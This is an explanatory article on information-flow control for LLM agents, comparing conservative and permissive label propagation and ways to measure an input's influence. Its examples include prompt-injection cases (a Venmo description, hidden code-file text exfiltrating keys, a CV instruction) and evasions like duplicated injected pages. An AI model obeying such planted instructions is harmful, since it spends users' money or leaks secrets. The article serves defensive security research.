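# Labelling a language model's output by the inputs that influenced it

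## Why does everything a language model writes end up labelled untrusted?

Information-flow control (IFC) is a family of computer-security techniques that attach labels to data, track those labels as a program runs, and block uses of the data that the labels forbid. The theory dates from the 1970s, when it was meant mainly for military and multi-user computers. In the past few years, researchers have applied IFC to AI agents, which are programs in which a large language model acts on a user's behalf through email, web browsers, payment services and other software.

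Labels are hard to track in agents because a language model reads all its input at once, and nobody can point to the line of code where one input became one part of the output. The cautious rule, called conservative propagation, therefore gives the output the most restrictive label of anything the model read. After a few steps, this rule forbids much of the work the user asked for. The alternative, permissive propagation, estimates which inputs influenced an output and passes on only their labels. Its security depends on how accurate the estimates are and on what happens when they are wrong.

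### Agents and planted instructions

An agent runs in a loop. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the application sends the model a conversation history and a list of tools, which are functions the model can ask the application to run. The model returns either an answer for the user or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the application runs the tool, appends the result to the history and queries the model again. This growing history is the model's context. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates retrieval tools, which fetch information, from execution tools, which change something in the world, for example by sending an email or running a command.

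An agent with both kinds of tool is open to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, document or message that the agent later fetches, and the model follows them. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the payment app Venmo. An attacker, Mallory, pays the user and hides instructions in the payment's description. When the user later asks about recent transactions, the tool returns the description, and the model sends Mallory $100. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a similar failure in a real product, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Text hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and send them out inside a network address lookup. The product asked for approval before many commands that could send data out, but not before `ping`.

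Developers can train models to ignore malicious text, or filter it out, but Costa and colleagues object that these defences are probabilistic and give no firm assurance. Developers can also ask the user to confirm every tool call, but Zhong and colleagues point out that people who are constantly prompted start approving without reading. In principle, information-flow control (IFC) avoids both problems because it checks where data came from rather than whether it looks malicious.

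### Labels, the lattice and the join

An integrity label records how far to trust the data, and a confidentiality label records who may see it. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) credits Biba with the observation that the two mirror each other, since confidentiality keeps information from flowing to the wrong destinations and integrity keeps it from flowing in from the wrong sources.

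Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) showed that, under mild assumptions, a system's labels form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two labels have a least upper bound, called their join. A ⊑ B means that data with label A may flow to a place meant for label B. The smallest integrity lattice has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), with T ⊑ U. The smallest confidentiality lattice has public (L, for low) and secret (H, for high), with L ⊑ H. Higher labels are more restrictive, so trusted is below untrusted because trusted data may go anywhere untrusted data may go, and to some other places as well.

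The join, written ⊔, is the least restrictive label that covers all the labels going in. So T ⊔ U = U and L ⊔ H = H. Pairing the two lattices gives four labels, from (T, L) at the bottom to (U, H) at the top, and a text that draws on a public web page (U, L) and a trusted internal memo (T, H) gets (U, H), the worse half of each. Labels can also be finer than this. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read a text derived from both. (Some systems turn the integrity order upside down and combine integrity labels with a greatest lower bound, as *SPA* (2026) does. The effect is the same.)

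Denning argues for the join by considering a system that allows `c := a + b` but forbids `c := a`. Anyone could set `b` to zero and run the permitted statement to copy `a` into `c`. The result of a computation must therefore carry at least the label of each operand.

In an agent, labels take effect only when they are checked against a tool policy, a rule stating which labels a tool call may carry. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. A consequential call may proceed only if the join of the labels on the call and all its arguments is trusted. A call that sends data out may proceed only if every recipient is allowed to read that data. The application applies the policy just before it runs the tool, so persuasive wording in an injected instruction does not affect the check.

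### Booking a hotel

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book the hotel recommended on the company travel page. When the assistant has looked up the hotel and is ready to book it, its context holds three items.

| Item in the context | Integrity label |
|---|---|
| The user's request | Trusted |
| The company travel page | Trusted |
| A public review page | Untrusted |

The booking tool spends money, so its policy accepts only trusted calls. The model writes a call that names the hotel on the travel page, as the user wanted. Conservative propagation labels the call untrusted (T ⊔ T ⊔ U = U), so the application blocks the booking or asks the user to confirm it.

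The block is right if one of the reviews contains an instruction to book somewhere else and the model obeyed it. If the reviews are only guests complaining about breakfast, and the model took the hotel's name from the travel page, the block achieves nothing. Conservative propagation cannot distinguish these cases because the labels in the context are the same in both.

### What a program shows and a model call hides

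Ordinary software would handle this booking without trouble. Written as a program, it might read:

```
hotel  := recommendation(travel_page)
rating := average_score(review_page)
book(hotel)
```

Under Denning's rules, an assignment gives its target only the join of the labels on the right-hand side. So `hotel` is trusted, `rating` is untrusted, and `book(hotel)` is allowed, even though the same program handled the reviews one line earlier.

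Programs can also leak information through implicit flows. Denning's example is `if a = 0 then b := 0`. Nothing copies `a` into `b`, but if `b` was non-zero beforehand, its value afterwards reveals whether `a` was zero, even if the assignment never ran. A run-time monitor observes only the branch the program took. To be safe, it has to keep the label of `a` on everything that follows, so labels only ever rise. Sabelfeld and Myers call this label creep and judge that it makes purely run-time labelling "too restrictive to be generally useful". They propose analysing the source code before the program runs. A compiler can check both branches and, if neither contains an insecure assignment, let the label drop again after the `if`.

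A compiler cannot inspect a model call because, as Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sightline*, the transformation happens in the model's weights and no program text describes it. The transformer, the standard architecture, moves information between positions in the text by attention, which draws on every input at least a little. At a model call, program analyses have therefore had only the crude options of dropping all the labels or merging them all. Costa and colleagues merge them in their basic loop, where each response carries the join of the whole history's label and the tool descriptions' labels. They describe this rule as sound but possibly too conservative.

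"Sound" here means that no output carries a label more permissive than the inputs it depended on. Yan and Yin, writing about trackers for compiled programs, call rules sound if they have no false negatives and precise if they have no false positives. An unsound tracker leaves out the label of an input that affected the output (under-tainting), while an imprecise one keeps the label of an input that did not (over-tainting). Every existing program tracker that Yan and Yin surveyed was unsound, imprecise or both.

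Conservative propagation never under-taints a model's output, but Costa and colleagues acknowledge a limit to its guarantee over a whole agent run. Although their system stops secret data from flowing directly into a public place, someone who can watch which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something about the secrets that influenced those choices.

Estimates of how much this sound approach over-taints differ widely. Xu and colleagues examined model calls from 2,103 families of open-source repositories and found that 12–14% of placeholders, the slots in a prompt that a program fills with data, never reached the output. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) reports on a rule that assumed attacker-controlled text in any placeholder would reach a given dangerous operation. The rule caught every real flow, but only 31.2% of its warnings were correct. The incorrect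 warnings include cases where the surrounding program never carries the model's output to the dangerous operation, so this figure overstates the over-tainting at the model call itself.

The 12–14% may well understate the waste for agents. Developers write prompt templates by hand and mostly include what they expect the model to need, whereas an agent's history collects whatever its tools return. With two labels, a single untrusted page among twenty trusted ones makes the output untrusted, even if that page is irrelevant.

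The model's output goes back into the history, so once the review page has arrived, the calendar entry and the expense form that the assistant writes next are untrusted as well. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated labels spreading this way among groups of agents. They generated random tasks of up to 20 interdependent tool calls, marked some calls as sources of sensitive data, and had each agent keep every label it encountered. They measured lost utility as the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one.

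Labels spread less in layouts with more direct links between agents (a rank correlation of −0.96), because sensitive data passed through fewer uninvolved agents. With four sensitive calls out of 20 and five agents doing the work, routing everything through a central hub increased the spread by about 5 percentage points compared with ideal wiring. Labels still spread under ideal wiring, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that system design alone cannot prevent it. The simulation involved no language model and its tasks were random graphs, so the percentages are weak evidence about any real product. The tendency of labels to spread is safer to rely on, since it follows from a rule under which labels can rise but never fall.

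### Passing on fewer labels

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) proposed propagating only the labels of the inputs that influenced the output. An influence estimator is any procedure that decides which inputs affected an output. In the hotel case, it would ideally pick out the request and the travel page. The join of their labels is T, so the booking would go through.

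The application can act on that result in two ways. Under *relabelling only*, it keeps the call that the model wrote after reading all three texts and changes the label to trusted. Under *regeneration*, it discards that call, runs the model again on only the request and the travel page, and uses the new call. Siddiqui and colleagues regenerate, while the tool that Xu and colleagues built labels a recorded output without changing it. The choice matters a great deal for security when the estimator is wrong. Both approaches first require a definition of "influence".

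### Relaxing a label on purpose

IFC has long had ways to lower a label deliberately, and permissive propagation is easy to confuse with them. One is declassification, which releases secret information on purpose. *Declassification* (Sabelfeld and Sands) gives the examples of publishing the average salary from a secret payroll database and checking a password, which leaks a little even when the login fails because the attacker learns that the guess was wrong. The integrity counterpart is endorsement. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) defines it as treating information as more trustworthy than information that has influenced it.

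That definition assumes that the influence exists. The average salary depends on every salary in the database, and someone with authority has decided that the average may be released. In the hotel case, suppose the user wants the booking only if guests say the lift works, so the reviews have to influence the decision. An endorsement might then rely on a separate model with no tools, which reads the reviews and returns only yes or no. Costa and colleagues allow a policy to accept such an answer in a consequential call, on the grounds that the untrusted text then controls a single bit.

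Permissive propagation rests instead on a factual claim, that the reviews had no influence on the booking. If that is true, "trusted" was the correct label all along and nobody has to authorise a change. But skipping authorisation also removes the safeguards that apply to a deliberate relaxation. Designers can limit what a system may release, who may release it, and where and when, the four headings under which Sabelfeld and Sands sort the field. They can also require *robust declassification*, under which an attacker who interferes with the system learns no more than one who only watches. If an estimator wrongly clears the review page, it has in effect endorsed a stranger's text without anyone's approval, and the stranger may have written that text to mislead the estimator.

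## What does it mean for an input to influence an output?

Siddiqui and colleagues drop a document's label if the model could have done about as well without the document. Xu and colleagues drop an input's label if the output shows no sign that the model used the input. These tests can give opposite results for the same document. Researchers in security and philosophy have at least three more definitions of influence, and an estimator can only be right or wrong relative to a particular definition.

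Four versions of the hotel booking show the differences. In each, the assistant has read the company travel page, which recommends the Harbour Hotel, and the public review page.

- *Irrelevant:* the reviews complain about breakfast, and the assistant books the Harbour.
- *Repeated:* the reviews recommend the Harbour too, and the assistant books it.
- *Injected:* one review contains an instruction to book the Grand instead, and the assistant obeys.
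- *Yes or no:* the user wants the Harbour only if guests say its lift works. They do, and the assistant books it.

### Noninterference

The strictest definition comes from work on shared computers. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, call one group of users noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. This means that deleting the first group's commands from any possible sequence of commands must leave the second group's output unchanged.

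Sabelfeld and Myers describe the version used for programs, in which an attacker cannot tell apart two runs that differ only in their confidential input. Both versions give the same result in the hotel case. If every review page leads to the same booking as no review page, then any two review pages lead to the same booking.

A language model picks its words at random, so the comparison has to be between probabilities. Write r for the trusted inputs, v for the review page and p(y | r, v) for the probability that the model writes y. Noninterference then requires

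p(y | r, v) = p(y | r, v′) for every y, r, v and v′.

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) starts from this condition and relaxes it slightly for programs that may never finish.

An ordinary model call does not meet the condition, which fails if any possible review page would even slightly change the odds of any booking. Because the condition covers everything the page could have contained, it fails for the breakfast reviews as well as for the injected instruction. In *GIF*, Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) consider it too strong a target for agents for this reason.

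A system built around a model can still satisfy noninterference. Garby and colleagues give a computer-checked proof of their relaxed version for LLMbda, a small programming language for writing agents. The proof doesn't require the model to ignore any of its input, because LLMbda gives each response the label of the whole conversation that produced it. This is conservative propagation, so it blocks work in the same way.

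### Deleting the page and running again

Courts use a narrower test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) distinguishes general causal claims, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, from claims about one event, such as that faulty brakes caused a particular accident. The but-for test applies to single events. In the hotel case, the application deletes the review page, reruns the model and compares the bookings. This is Goguen and Meseguer's deletion applied to one run instead of all runs.

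A second run may differ by chance even with the same input, which complicates the comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes a version by the philosopher David Lewis that allows for chance, in which an event depends on a cause if the event would have been much less likely without it. For a model, that means comparing the probability of the booking with and without the page.

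The choice of replacement also matters. In Halpern's formal version, a variable's value is a but-for cause if *some* other value would have prevented the outcome. This works well when the variable records whether someone threw a rock, because there is only one other value. But a review page could be replaced with many different texts. Read literally, the definition makes the breakfast reviews a cause of the Harbour booking, because a malicious page telling the assistant to book the Grand could have prevented it. Practical tests avoid this by fixing the alternative in advance. They delete the input or, as *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) does, replace it with neutral content.

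Under the deletion test, the injected instruction has an effect and the irrelevant and repeated reviews do not. The yes-or-no case depends on what the assistant does without reviews. A careful assistant would not book, so the page counts as a cause, but a careless one would book anyway, and the test would miss that it had relied on the page.

Sufficiency of the rest is easier to satisfy, because the output may change as long as it gets no worse. Costa and colleagues, for example, describe Siddiqui and colleagues' regenerated answers as comparable in utility to the originals. Suppose the user also wants a paragraph explaining the choice of hotel. Without the reviews, the paragraph loses a remark about the view from the upper floors, so it depended on the reviews in the but-for sense. But if the user would be just as happy with the shorter paragraph, the rest was sufficient.

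This makes the result depend on what "worse" means, and in the injected case it can go either way. Siddiqui and colleagues measure how probable the original text remains without the dropped documents, within a set tolerance. Nothing in the trusted inputs makes a booking at the Grand likely, so the output keeps the review page's label. If one instead measures how well the output serves the user, the trusted inputs alone produce a better output than the full context, and the page's label is removed. That is fine if the application reruns the call without the page, because the new call books the Harbour. If the application only relabels the existing output, the attacker's booking gets a trusted label.

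### Small changes and visible traces

Local sensitivity measures influence without deleting anything. A model first converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. Štorek and colleagues estimate how much the probabilities of the next token change when the embeddings of one passage change slightly and the rest of the prompt stays fixed. They express the result in bits of information.

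The running example is a hiring agent that reads a CV containing a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. The instruction scores 82 bits, the employer's hiring criteria 27, and the remaining neutral text 16. This is the desired ranking, but the neutral text scores well above zero, so a designer still has to choose a cut-off.

Xu and colleagues prove that local sensitivity can almost vanish for an input that decides the output. Their two-token example fits the yes-or-no booking well. Let u be 1 if the reviews say the lift works and −1 if they say it is broken. Suppose the model's score for "book" is 20u and its score for "do not book" is 0. The usual conversion from scores to probabilities gives

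p(book) = 1 / (1 + e^(−20u)).

At u = 1, the model books with a probability about two in a billion short of certainty. The slope of the log-probability there is about 4 × 10⁻⁸, so a small change in u has practically no effect. At u = −1, the model declines with the same near-certainty. The reviews therefore determine whether the model books or declines, yet a measurement taken near u = 1 detects almost no influence. High confidence is common in real use. Xu and colleagues found that, for one in five of its outputs, the open model Qwen3-8B left less than 1% of the probability to other tokens.

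They judge correctness by a different notion, reach. An input reaches the output if the output visibly copies or transforms its content, or if that content determines a decision, a selection, a computed value or the output's format. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* grades how much of the content survives on five levels:

| What survives | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact words | "GDP of France" reappears in the answer |
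| The meaning | "fix the login bug" becomes "Resolve the authentication issue" |
| The main points | 500 words become a two-sentence summary |
| A single signal | A product review becomes the score "4" |
| Nothing visible | "You are a helpful assistant" leaves no trace |

The last example shows a limit of reach. An opening line such as "You are a helpful assistant" may well affect the tone of everything the model writes. Deleting it could change the output, so it might pass a but-for test. But it does not reach the output, because nobody could point to its effect there.

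Reach covers the yes-or-no booking, however confident the model was, because the reviews determined a decision. It also covers the repeated recommendation. The Harbour's name appears in the booking and on both pages, and someone reading the prompt and the output cannot tell which copy the model used.

### The verdicts side by side

Each cell below shows whether the review page counts as an influence on the booking. For noninterference, "yes" means that the condition fails. For sufficiency, it means that the other inputs were not enough.

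| Notion | Irrelevant | Repeated | Injected | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| But-for dependence (deletion) | No | No | Yes | Yes, if the assistant would not book without reviews |
| Sufficiency of the rest | No | No | Yes if scored on the original call, no if scored on the user's goal | Yes, if the assistant would not book without reviews |
| Local sensitivity | Low | Depends on the model | Usually high | Near zero if the model is confident |
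| Reach | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The noninterference test has the same result in every column, so it doesn't help decide which labels to drop. In the yes-or-no column, the reviews do influence the output, as the user asked, so an accurate estimator should keep the untrusted label there. The booking can go ahead without a confirmation only if somebody explicitly endorses the reviews' answer.

### Two copies that each look unnecessary

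The repeated recommendation is a mild case of an old problem about causes. In an example that Halpern takes from Paul and Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so her throw is not a cause under the but-for test.

Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause produces the effect and the other would have produced it if the first had been absent. In overdetermination, both causes operate fully and either would have been enough. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) points out that a but-for test on one cause at a time fails in both situations. In the hotel example, the model may have copied the Harbour's name from the travel page, from the reviews or from both. Deleting the reviews produces the same booking in all three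 cases.

This does little harm if one of the copies is trusted, because the travel page supports the booking by itself. But an attacker could plant the same instruction on two review pages and get the assistant to book the Grand. Deleting either page leaves the instruction on the other, so the booking does not change. A tester who deletes one page at a time would conclude that neither influenced the booking, and the attacker's booking would be labelled trusted. Xu and colleagues prove that with any number of interchangeable copies, deleting a single copy has no effect, and only deleting all of them changes the output. They also measured how poorly single deletions perform on duplicated text.

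Halpern's definition handles the two planted pages by allowing a set of events to be the cause, provided no smaller set within it also qualifies. Neither page is a cause alone, but the pair is, so each page is part of a cause. Searching for such sets takes a lot of computation, because 20 items in a context have over a million subsets. An application that only needs to determine whether the booking is trusted can avoid the search by deleting all the untrusted items at once.

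Preemption is harder to handle. To show that Suzy broke the bottle, Halpern holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit it, and then imagines Suzy not throwing. For a model, we would have to hold fixed the fact that it did not take the name from the travel page. That fact, if there is one, is about the model's internal computation. Rerunning the model without the source it used does not hold that fact fixed, because the model recomputes everything and can take the name from the travel page instead.

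### When something missing shapes the output

Suppose the user asks the assistant to book the Harbour *unless* a guest says the lift is broken, rather than *only if* guests say it works. The reviews do not mention the lift, so the assistant books the Harbour.

If the review page is deleted, there is still no complaint about the lift, so the assistant still books the Harbour. The booking therefore does not depend on the page under the but-for test, and the remaining inputs are sufficient to produce it. Nudging the embeddings of a review about breakfast is also unlikely to change much. Reach is doubtful, because one can argue that the page determined the decision but cannot point to a sentence on it that did. Yet a single added review complaining about the lift could have stopped the booking, and a hotel owner who can get bad reviews taken down controls the outcome.

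In Denning's `if a = 0 then b := 0`, `b` can reveal information about `a` even when the assignment doesn't run. This is called an implicit flow. Garby and colleagues found a version of it in CaMeL, an agent defence in which a model writes a program and an interpreter tracks labels as the program runs. In their example, the program should not reveal whether an account balance exceeds a threshold. The variable `rich` starts as true and public, and the program sets it to false only if the balance is low. CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch taken, so when the balance is high, `rich` is never marked as secret. CaMeL then lets the program email the value of `rich` to an attacker, who learns that the balance is high.

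Nobody can list the branches that a language model did not take. The lift example and the 20u model both show that an estimator's result for one run covers only the text that was present and the replacement that the tester chose. It does not establish what the model would have done with any other text, so even an estimator that is perfectly accurate about recorded runs can leave open information flows through branches not taken.

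### Integrity, confidentiality and audit

For integrity, a verdict about one run can be enough, because the worry is that an attacker's text changed a consequential action. If the trusted inputs alone would have led to the same action, the attacker gained no more than a blank page would have given them. The right test is therefore sufficiency of the rest, which here means checking whether the model makes the same tool call when all untrusted inputs are deleted together. This test misses attackers who gain by leaving information out, such as a hotel owner who profits from a missing complaint.

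Xu and colleagues argue for reach instead, saying that a decision derived from an input must carry that input's label even when the model was certain. This is a good argument against relying on local sensitivity but a weaker one against sufficiency, because reach would keep the untrusted label in the repeated case, where the travel page justifies the booking by itself. Reach is still the safer choice for an application that only relabels recorded outputs and for which rerunning the model is impractical.

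Deleting an input to see whether the output changes can miss a leak of confidential information. Sabelfeld and Myers stress that confidentiality is a property of all the runs a program could make, because an observer learns by ruling out runs that would have looked different. Suppose the company keeps a secret memo of hotels under investigation, and the assistant books the Harbour unless the memo names it. The memo doesn't name the Harbour, so deleting the memo doesn't change the booking. An estimator based on deletion therefore labels the booking public, and the application sends it to the hotel. If the hotel's manager knows the rule, he or she can infer from the booking that the Harbour is not under investigation.

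The estimator can also create a leak. If it labels the output "secret" when the memo mattered and "public" when it did not, then whether the application blocks the message reveals something about the memo. Garby and colleagues identify a similar channel in CaMeL. Whether the policy blocks an attempt reveals one bit about the secret, and an ordinary retry loop around the interpreter lets an attacker collect many bits. Confidentiality therefore requires noninterference or, failing that, a limit on how much an observer could learn across all possible secrets. Štorek and colleagues measure an amount of information, but only for small changes around one prompt.

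An auditor asks what happened in a run that is already over, so single-run notions are the right ones to use. Cai and colleagues combine two of them. They first look for the untrusted content, or paraphrases of it, in the arguments of a tool call, a test that is close to reach. If they find none, they test whether the agent would still have made the call without the suspect content. In one of their examples, a poisoned search result tells an agent to submit its findings to an outside address before doing anything else, and the agent switches to a different tool. The agent's behaviour changes when neutral text replaces the search result, which is the evidence that the result was responsible. If two search results had carried the same instruction, the auditor would have needed to replace both to see this change.

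## How can rerunning the model on fewer documents find a better label?

An application can check whether the trusted inputs were enough to produce an output by hiding the other inputs and measuring how well the model can still produce it. Siddiqui and colleagues (released 2024; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025) built a complete procedure around this check. It looks for a more permissive label whose documents still support the output, then regenerates the output from those documents.

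### Testing labels instead of documents

Let x be the prompt and C the set of documents in the context. A document here is any labelled piece of text, such as a web page, an email or something the model wrote earlier in the conversation. If a document arrives without a label, the application gives it the most restrictive one.

The obvious approach is to try every subset of C, but n documents have 2ⁿ subsets. Siddiqui and colleagues avoid most of this work because the application needs a good label, not the smallest possible set of documents. If the output is going to be trusted, every trusted document can stay in the context, including the useless ones, without making the label any worse. So each candidate label L′ requires a test of only one set, its subcontext:

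C|L′ = all documents in C whose label is L′ or more permissive.

In the hotel case, the subcontext for "trusted" contains the travel page but not the reviews. The subcontext for "untrusted" is the whole context. With two labels, only one subcontext needs testing, however many documents the context contains.

The test asks how probable the original output y remains when the model sees only the subcontext. It uses perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts a text. If y has n tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i after reading everything before it, then

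perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token. A perplexity of 2 means that it was, on average, as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Siddiqui and colleagues define utility as negative perplexity, so that higher is better, and let a label pass if the loss of utility stays within a tolerance λ:

perplexity of y on the subcontext − perplexity of y on the full context ≤ λ.

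The test sets only an upper limit on the difference. If the reviews were distracting the model and y becomes more probable without them, the difference is negative and the label passes. Designers can also replace perplexity with another measure of utility, such as whether an answer is correct.

### The hotel booking with numbers

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the assistant writes a 12-token booking, and the designer has set λ to 0.2. The table shows the irrelevant and injected versions of the booking.

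| Booking | Perplexity, full context | Perplexity, trusted only | Difference | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour, irrelevant reviews | 1.30 | 1.42 | 0.12 | Trusted |
| Grand, injected instruction | 1.30 | 1.89 | 0.59 | Untrusted |

A perplexity of 1.30 corresponds to a typical token probability of 77% (1/1.30), and 1.42 to 70%. The model assigns a slightly lower probability to the Harbour booking without the reviews, but the change is within the tolerance.

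Suppose that, for the Grand, 11 of the 12 tokens are as probable as before, but the probability of the hotel's name falls 90-fold, from 0.9 to 0.01. Perplexity averages this drop over all 12 tokens, so it rises by a factor of 90^(1/12), or about 1.45, from 1.30 to 1.89, and the trusted label fails the test.

Averaging over tokens makes the test less sensitive for longer outputs. If the assistant had written 50 tokens, perhaps by adding a few polite sentences to the booking, the same 90-fold drop in probability would have raised perplexity by a factor of only 90^(1/50), or about 1.09, to 1.42, the figure that passed for the Harbour. With these settings, a 12-token output can become at most about 5.6 times less probable and still pass, but a 50-token output can become about 1,280 times less probable. A long output can therefore pass even if one decisive word changes. A designer could reduce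 this risk by scoring only the arguments of the tool call, or by testing each argument separately.

### Searching the lattice

With more than two labels, the application has to choose which subcontexts to test and in what order. The search starts from the label of the full context and tests the labels one step below it, which are more permissive. It continues down only from labels that pass the tolerance test. It keeps a passing label as a result when no label directly below it also passes.

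Suppose the assistant writes a note saying the Harbour's lift works. Its context contains the travel page, which is trusted and public (T, L), the reviews, which are untrusted and public (U, L), and an internal memo, which is trusted and secret (T, H). The reviews and the memo both say the lift works, but the travel page doesn't mention it. The full context has the label (U, H).

The search first drops the reviews, leaving the subcontext for (T, H). The memo still supports the note, so this label passes. The search then tries (T, L), which leaves only the travel page and makes the note improbable, so it keeps (T, H). Next, it goes back to the top and drops the memo instead. The reviews support the note, so (U, L) passes, and (T, L) fails as before.

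This produces two labels, (T, H) and (U, L). Neither is more permissive than the other, so the application has to choose. It would choose (T, H) if the note will be used to justify a payment and (U, L) if the note will be posted on a public website.

Every test compares a subcontext with the full context, not with the previous step, so that small losses can't add up past the tolerance. Otherwise, two steps that each raised perplexity by 0.15 would both pass at a tolerance of 0.2, though together they would raise it by 0.30.

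Skipping everything below a failed label saves work, but it assumes that adding documents never lowers utility, a property called monotonicity. If this holds and dropping the reviews already lowers utility too much, dropping the memo as well cannot raise it. Siddiqui and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that the search always ends and that, under monotonicity, it finds every minimal label, meaning every passing label with no passing label below it.

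Real models break the assumption because irrelevant or misleading text can distract them. Suppose a public travel page recommends the Harbour hotel, an internal notice says it has closed for repairs, and a secret note says it has reopened early. With all three documents, the assistant books the Harbour. When the search drops the secret note, the internal notice makes the booking improbable and the test fails. The search then stops and keeps the secret label without trying the public page alone, which would have supported the booking.

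For this reason Siddiqui and colleagues call the search a heuristic in practice. Skipping labels at least causes only cautious mistakes, which leave an output with a more restrictive label than necessary.

### Writing the output again

The search is one part of a wrapper that developers can put around an existing system. It has four steps:

1. Retrieve the documents C and run the model on x and C to get the output y.
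2. Join the labels in C and search below that label for labels that pass the tolerance test on y.
3. Choose one of them, L′, and run the model again on x and the subcontext C|L′ to get a new output y′.
4. Return y′ with the label L′.

In the hotel case, the system outputs the booking that the model wrote without the reviews. Siddiqui and colleagues base their safety claim on regenerating the output in this way.

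The first sign of an overly generous search is therefore a change in the output, such as a booking at the Harbour instead of the Grand.

Siddiqui and colleagues note that an attacker can still make the output less useful by adding distracting material that stops the search from finding a better label. In the hotel case, a review might keep the booking message untrusted by getting the assistant to include gossip from the review page.

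An answer's label can change from untrusted to trusted when a trusted source repeats what an untrusted source wrote. In one example, a user asks how to install a program, and an untrusted website gives a command that downloads a script and runs it with administrator rights. While the website is the only source, the answer is labelled untrusted. Once an IT administrator confirms the command in a trusted document, the model can produce the same answer from that document, and the label becomes trusted. Siddiqui and colleagues describe this as a natural way for users to endorse information.

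### Secure multi-execution

*Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* (Devriese and Piessens, 2010) proposed running ordinary programs once per label. Its example is a script on a webmail page that reads the text of the user's email and adds it to the address of an image on an outside server. When the browser loads the image, the server's owner receives the email.

Under secure multi-execution, the browser runs the script twice. In the public run, it replaces the email's text with an empty value, so the image request goes out but carries nothing private. In the secret run, the script gets the real text, but the browser suppresses the image request because that is a public output. Nobody has to analyse the script, because the public run never receives the real text and so can't send anything that depends on it.

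Devriese and Piessens prove that every program in their small model language satisfies noninterference when the system runs it this way, even against an observer who times the outputs. If a program was already secure, its inputs and outputs stay the same in any run that finishes. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Secure Multi-Execution*, call this transparency. An insecure program still runs, but its behaviour changes.

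The wrapper for language models has the same structure, but its tolerance test is a looser version of transparency. Siddiqui and colleagues count a permissive run as correct if the original output loses at most λ of its utility in that run.

But the two methods set labels differently. In secure multi-execution, each output channel has a fixed level and carries whatever the run at that level produces, even if the result is poor. The wrapper first examines an output made from the full context and then chooses a level.

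Repeating a model call is also simpler than repeating a program. A program that runs once for every level might ask the user "Are you sure?" each time, so Devriese and Piessens make the higher-level runs wait and reuse the answer from the lower-level one. A model call only produces text, so an application can repeat it any number of times, provided it runs the requested tool only once, at the end.

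### How often the search finds the right label

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the prompt-based method on the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, a family of open models from 2023. They compared it with a baseline called introspection, which meant asking the model which documents had influenced the output. The baseline's results depend heavily on the question's wording, so they regard its scores as a lower bound.

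The first experiment used invented personal records. One document might give a person's social security number, another the same person's date of birth, and a third both. A question asking for both facts has two correct sets of sources, and the search had to find every such set. Each of the 128 documents had its own label. The context for each of the 64 questions contained 14 documents, some of them irrelevant, so each question had 2¹⁴ (16,384) possible labels.

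The search returned exactly the right labels for 55 of the 64 questions (85.9%). Introspection did so for 1.6% with the smaller model and 12.7% with the larger one. The task may overstate the search's advantage, since a model asked about its sources could easily name one sufficient set and leave out the others.

Perplexity also had a weakness on these records. Because they all use the same phrasing, a record that contains none of an answer's facts can still help the model predict its wording. Siddiqui and colleagues added a filter that removes label combinations containing a label with a low average effect on perplexity. The filter raised exact matches by 6 percentage points on these records and made almost no difference in the second experiment.

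That experiment used 240 pairs of news articles on similar topics, each pairing a high-integrity article with a low-integrity one, and 3,465 questions that GPT-4 wrote about them. The high-integrity article was enough to answer 647 of the questions, so conservative propagation was too strict for those. The experimenters tried a perfect retriever, which always supplied the articles needed for the answer, and a realistic one, which sometimes missed them.

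| Retriever | Llama-2 size | Exact match | Improvable labels corrected | Missed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 7B | 74.7% | 56.7% | 22.7% |
| Perfect | 70B | 73.5% | 39.3% | 18.6% |
| Realistic | 7B | 63.8% | 49.8% | 30.3% |
| Realistic | 70B | 64.5% | 39.9% | 26.1% |

A "missed label" occurs when the search proposes a more permissive label but leaves out one that the reference answer needed. Siddiqui and colleagues report that this happened in about 23% "of the cases" for the smaller model with the perfect retriever. They define the rate as a share of the cases in which the system improved a label, but that definition doesn't fit the exact-match scores, so it's unclear what the 23% is a percentage of.

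By exact match, the search did worse than conservative propagation, which never improves a label but would have given the right one for the other 2,818 questions, 81% of the total. The search corrected over half of the needlessly strict labels with the smaller model, but it also dropped the low-integrity article for many questions that needed it. If the system regenerated its answer to such a question, the user would get one written without the necessary article. Siddiqui and colleagues attribute part of the fall in accuracy to the quality of GPT-4's questions.

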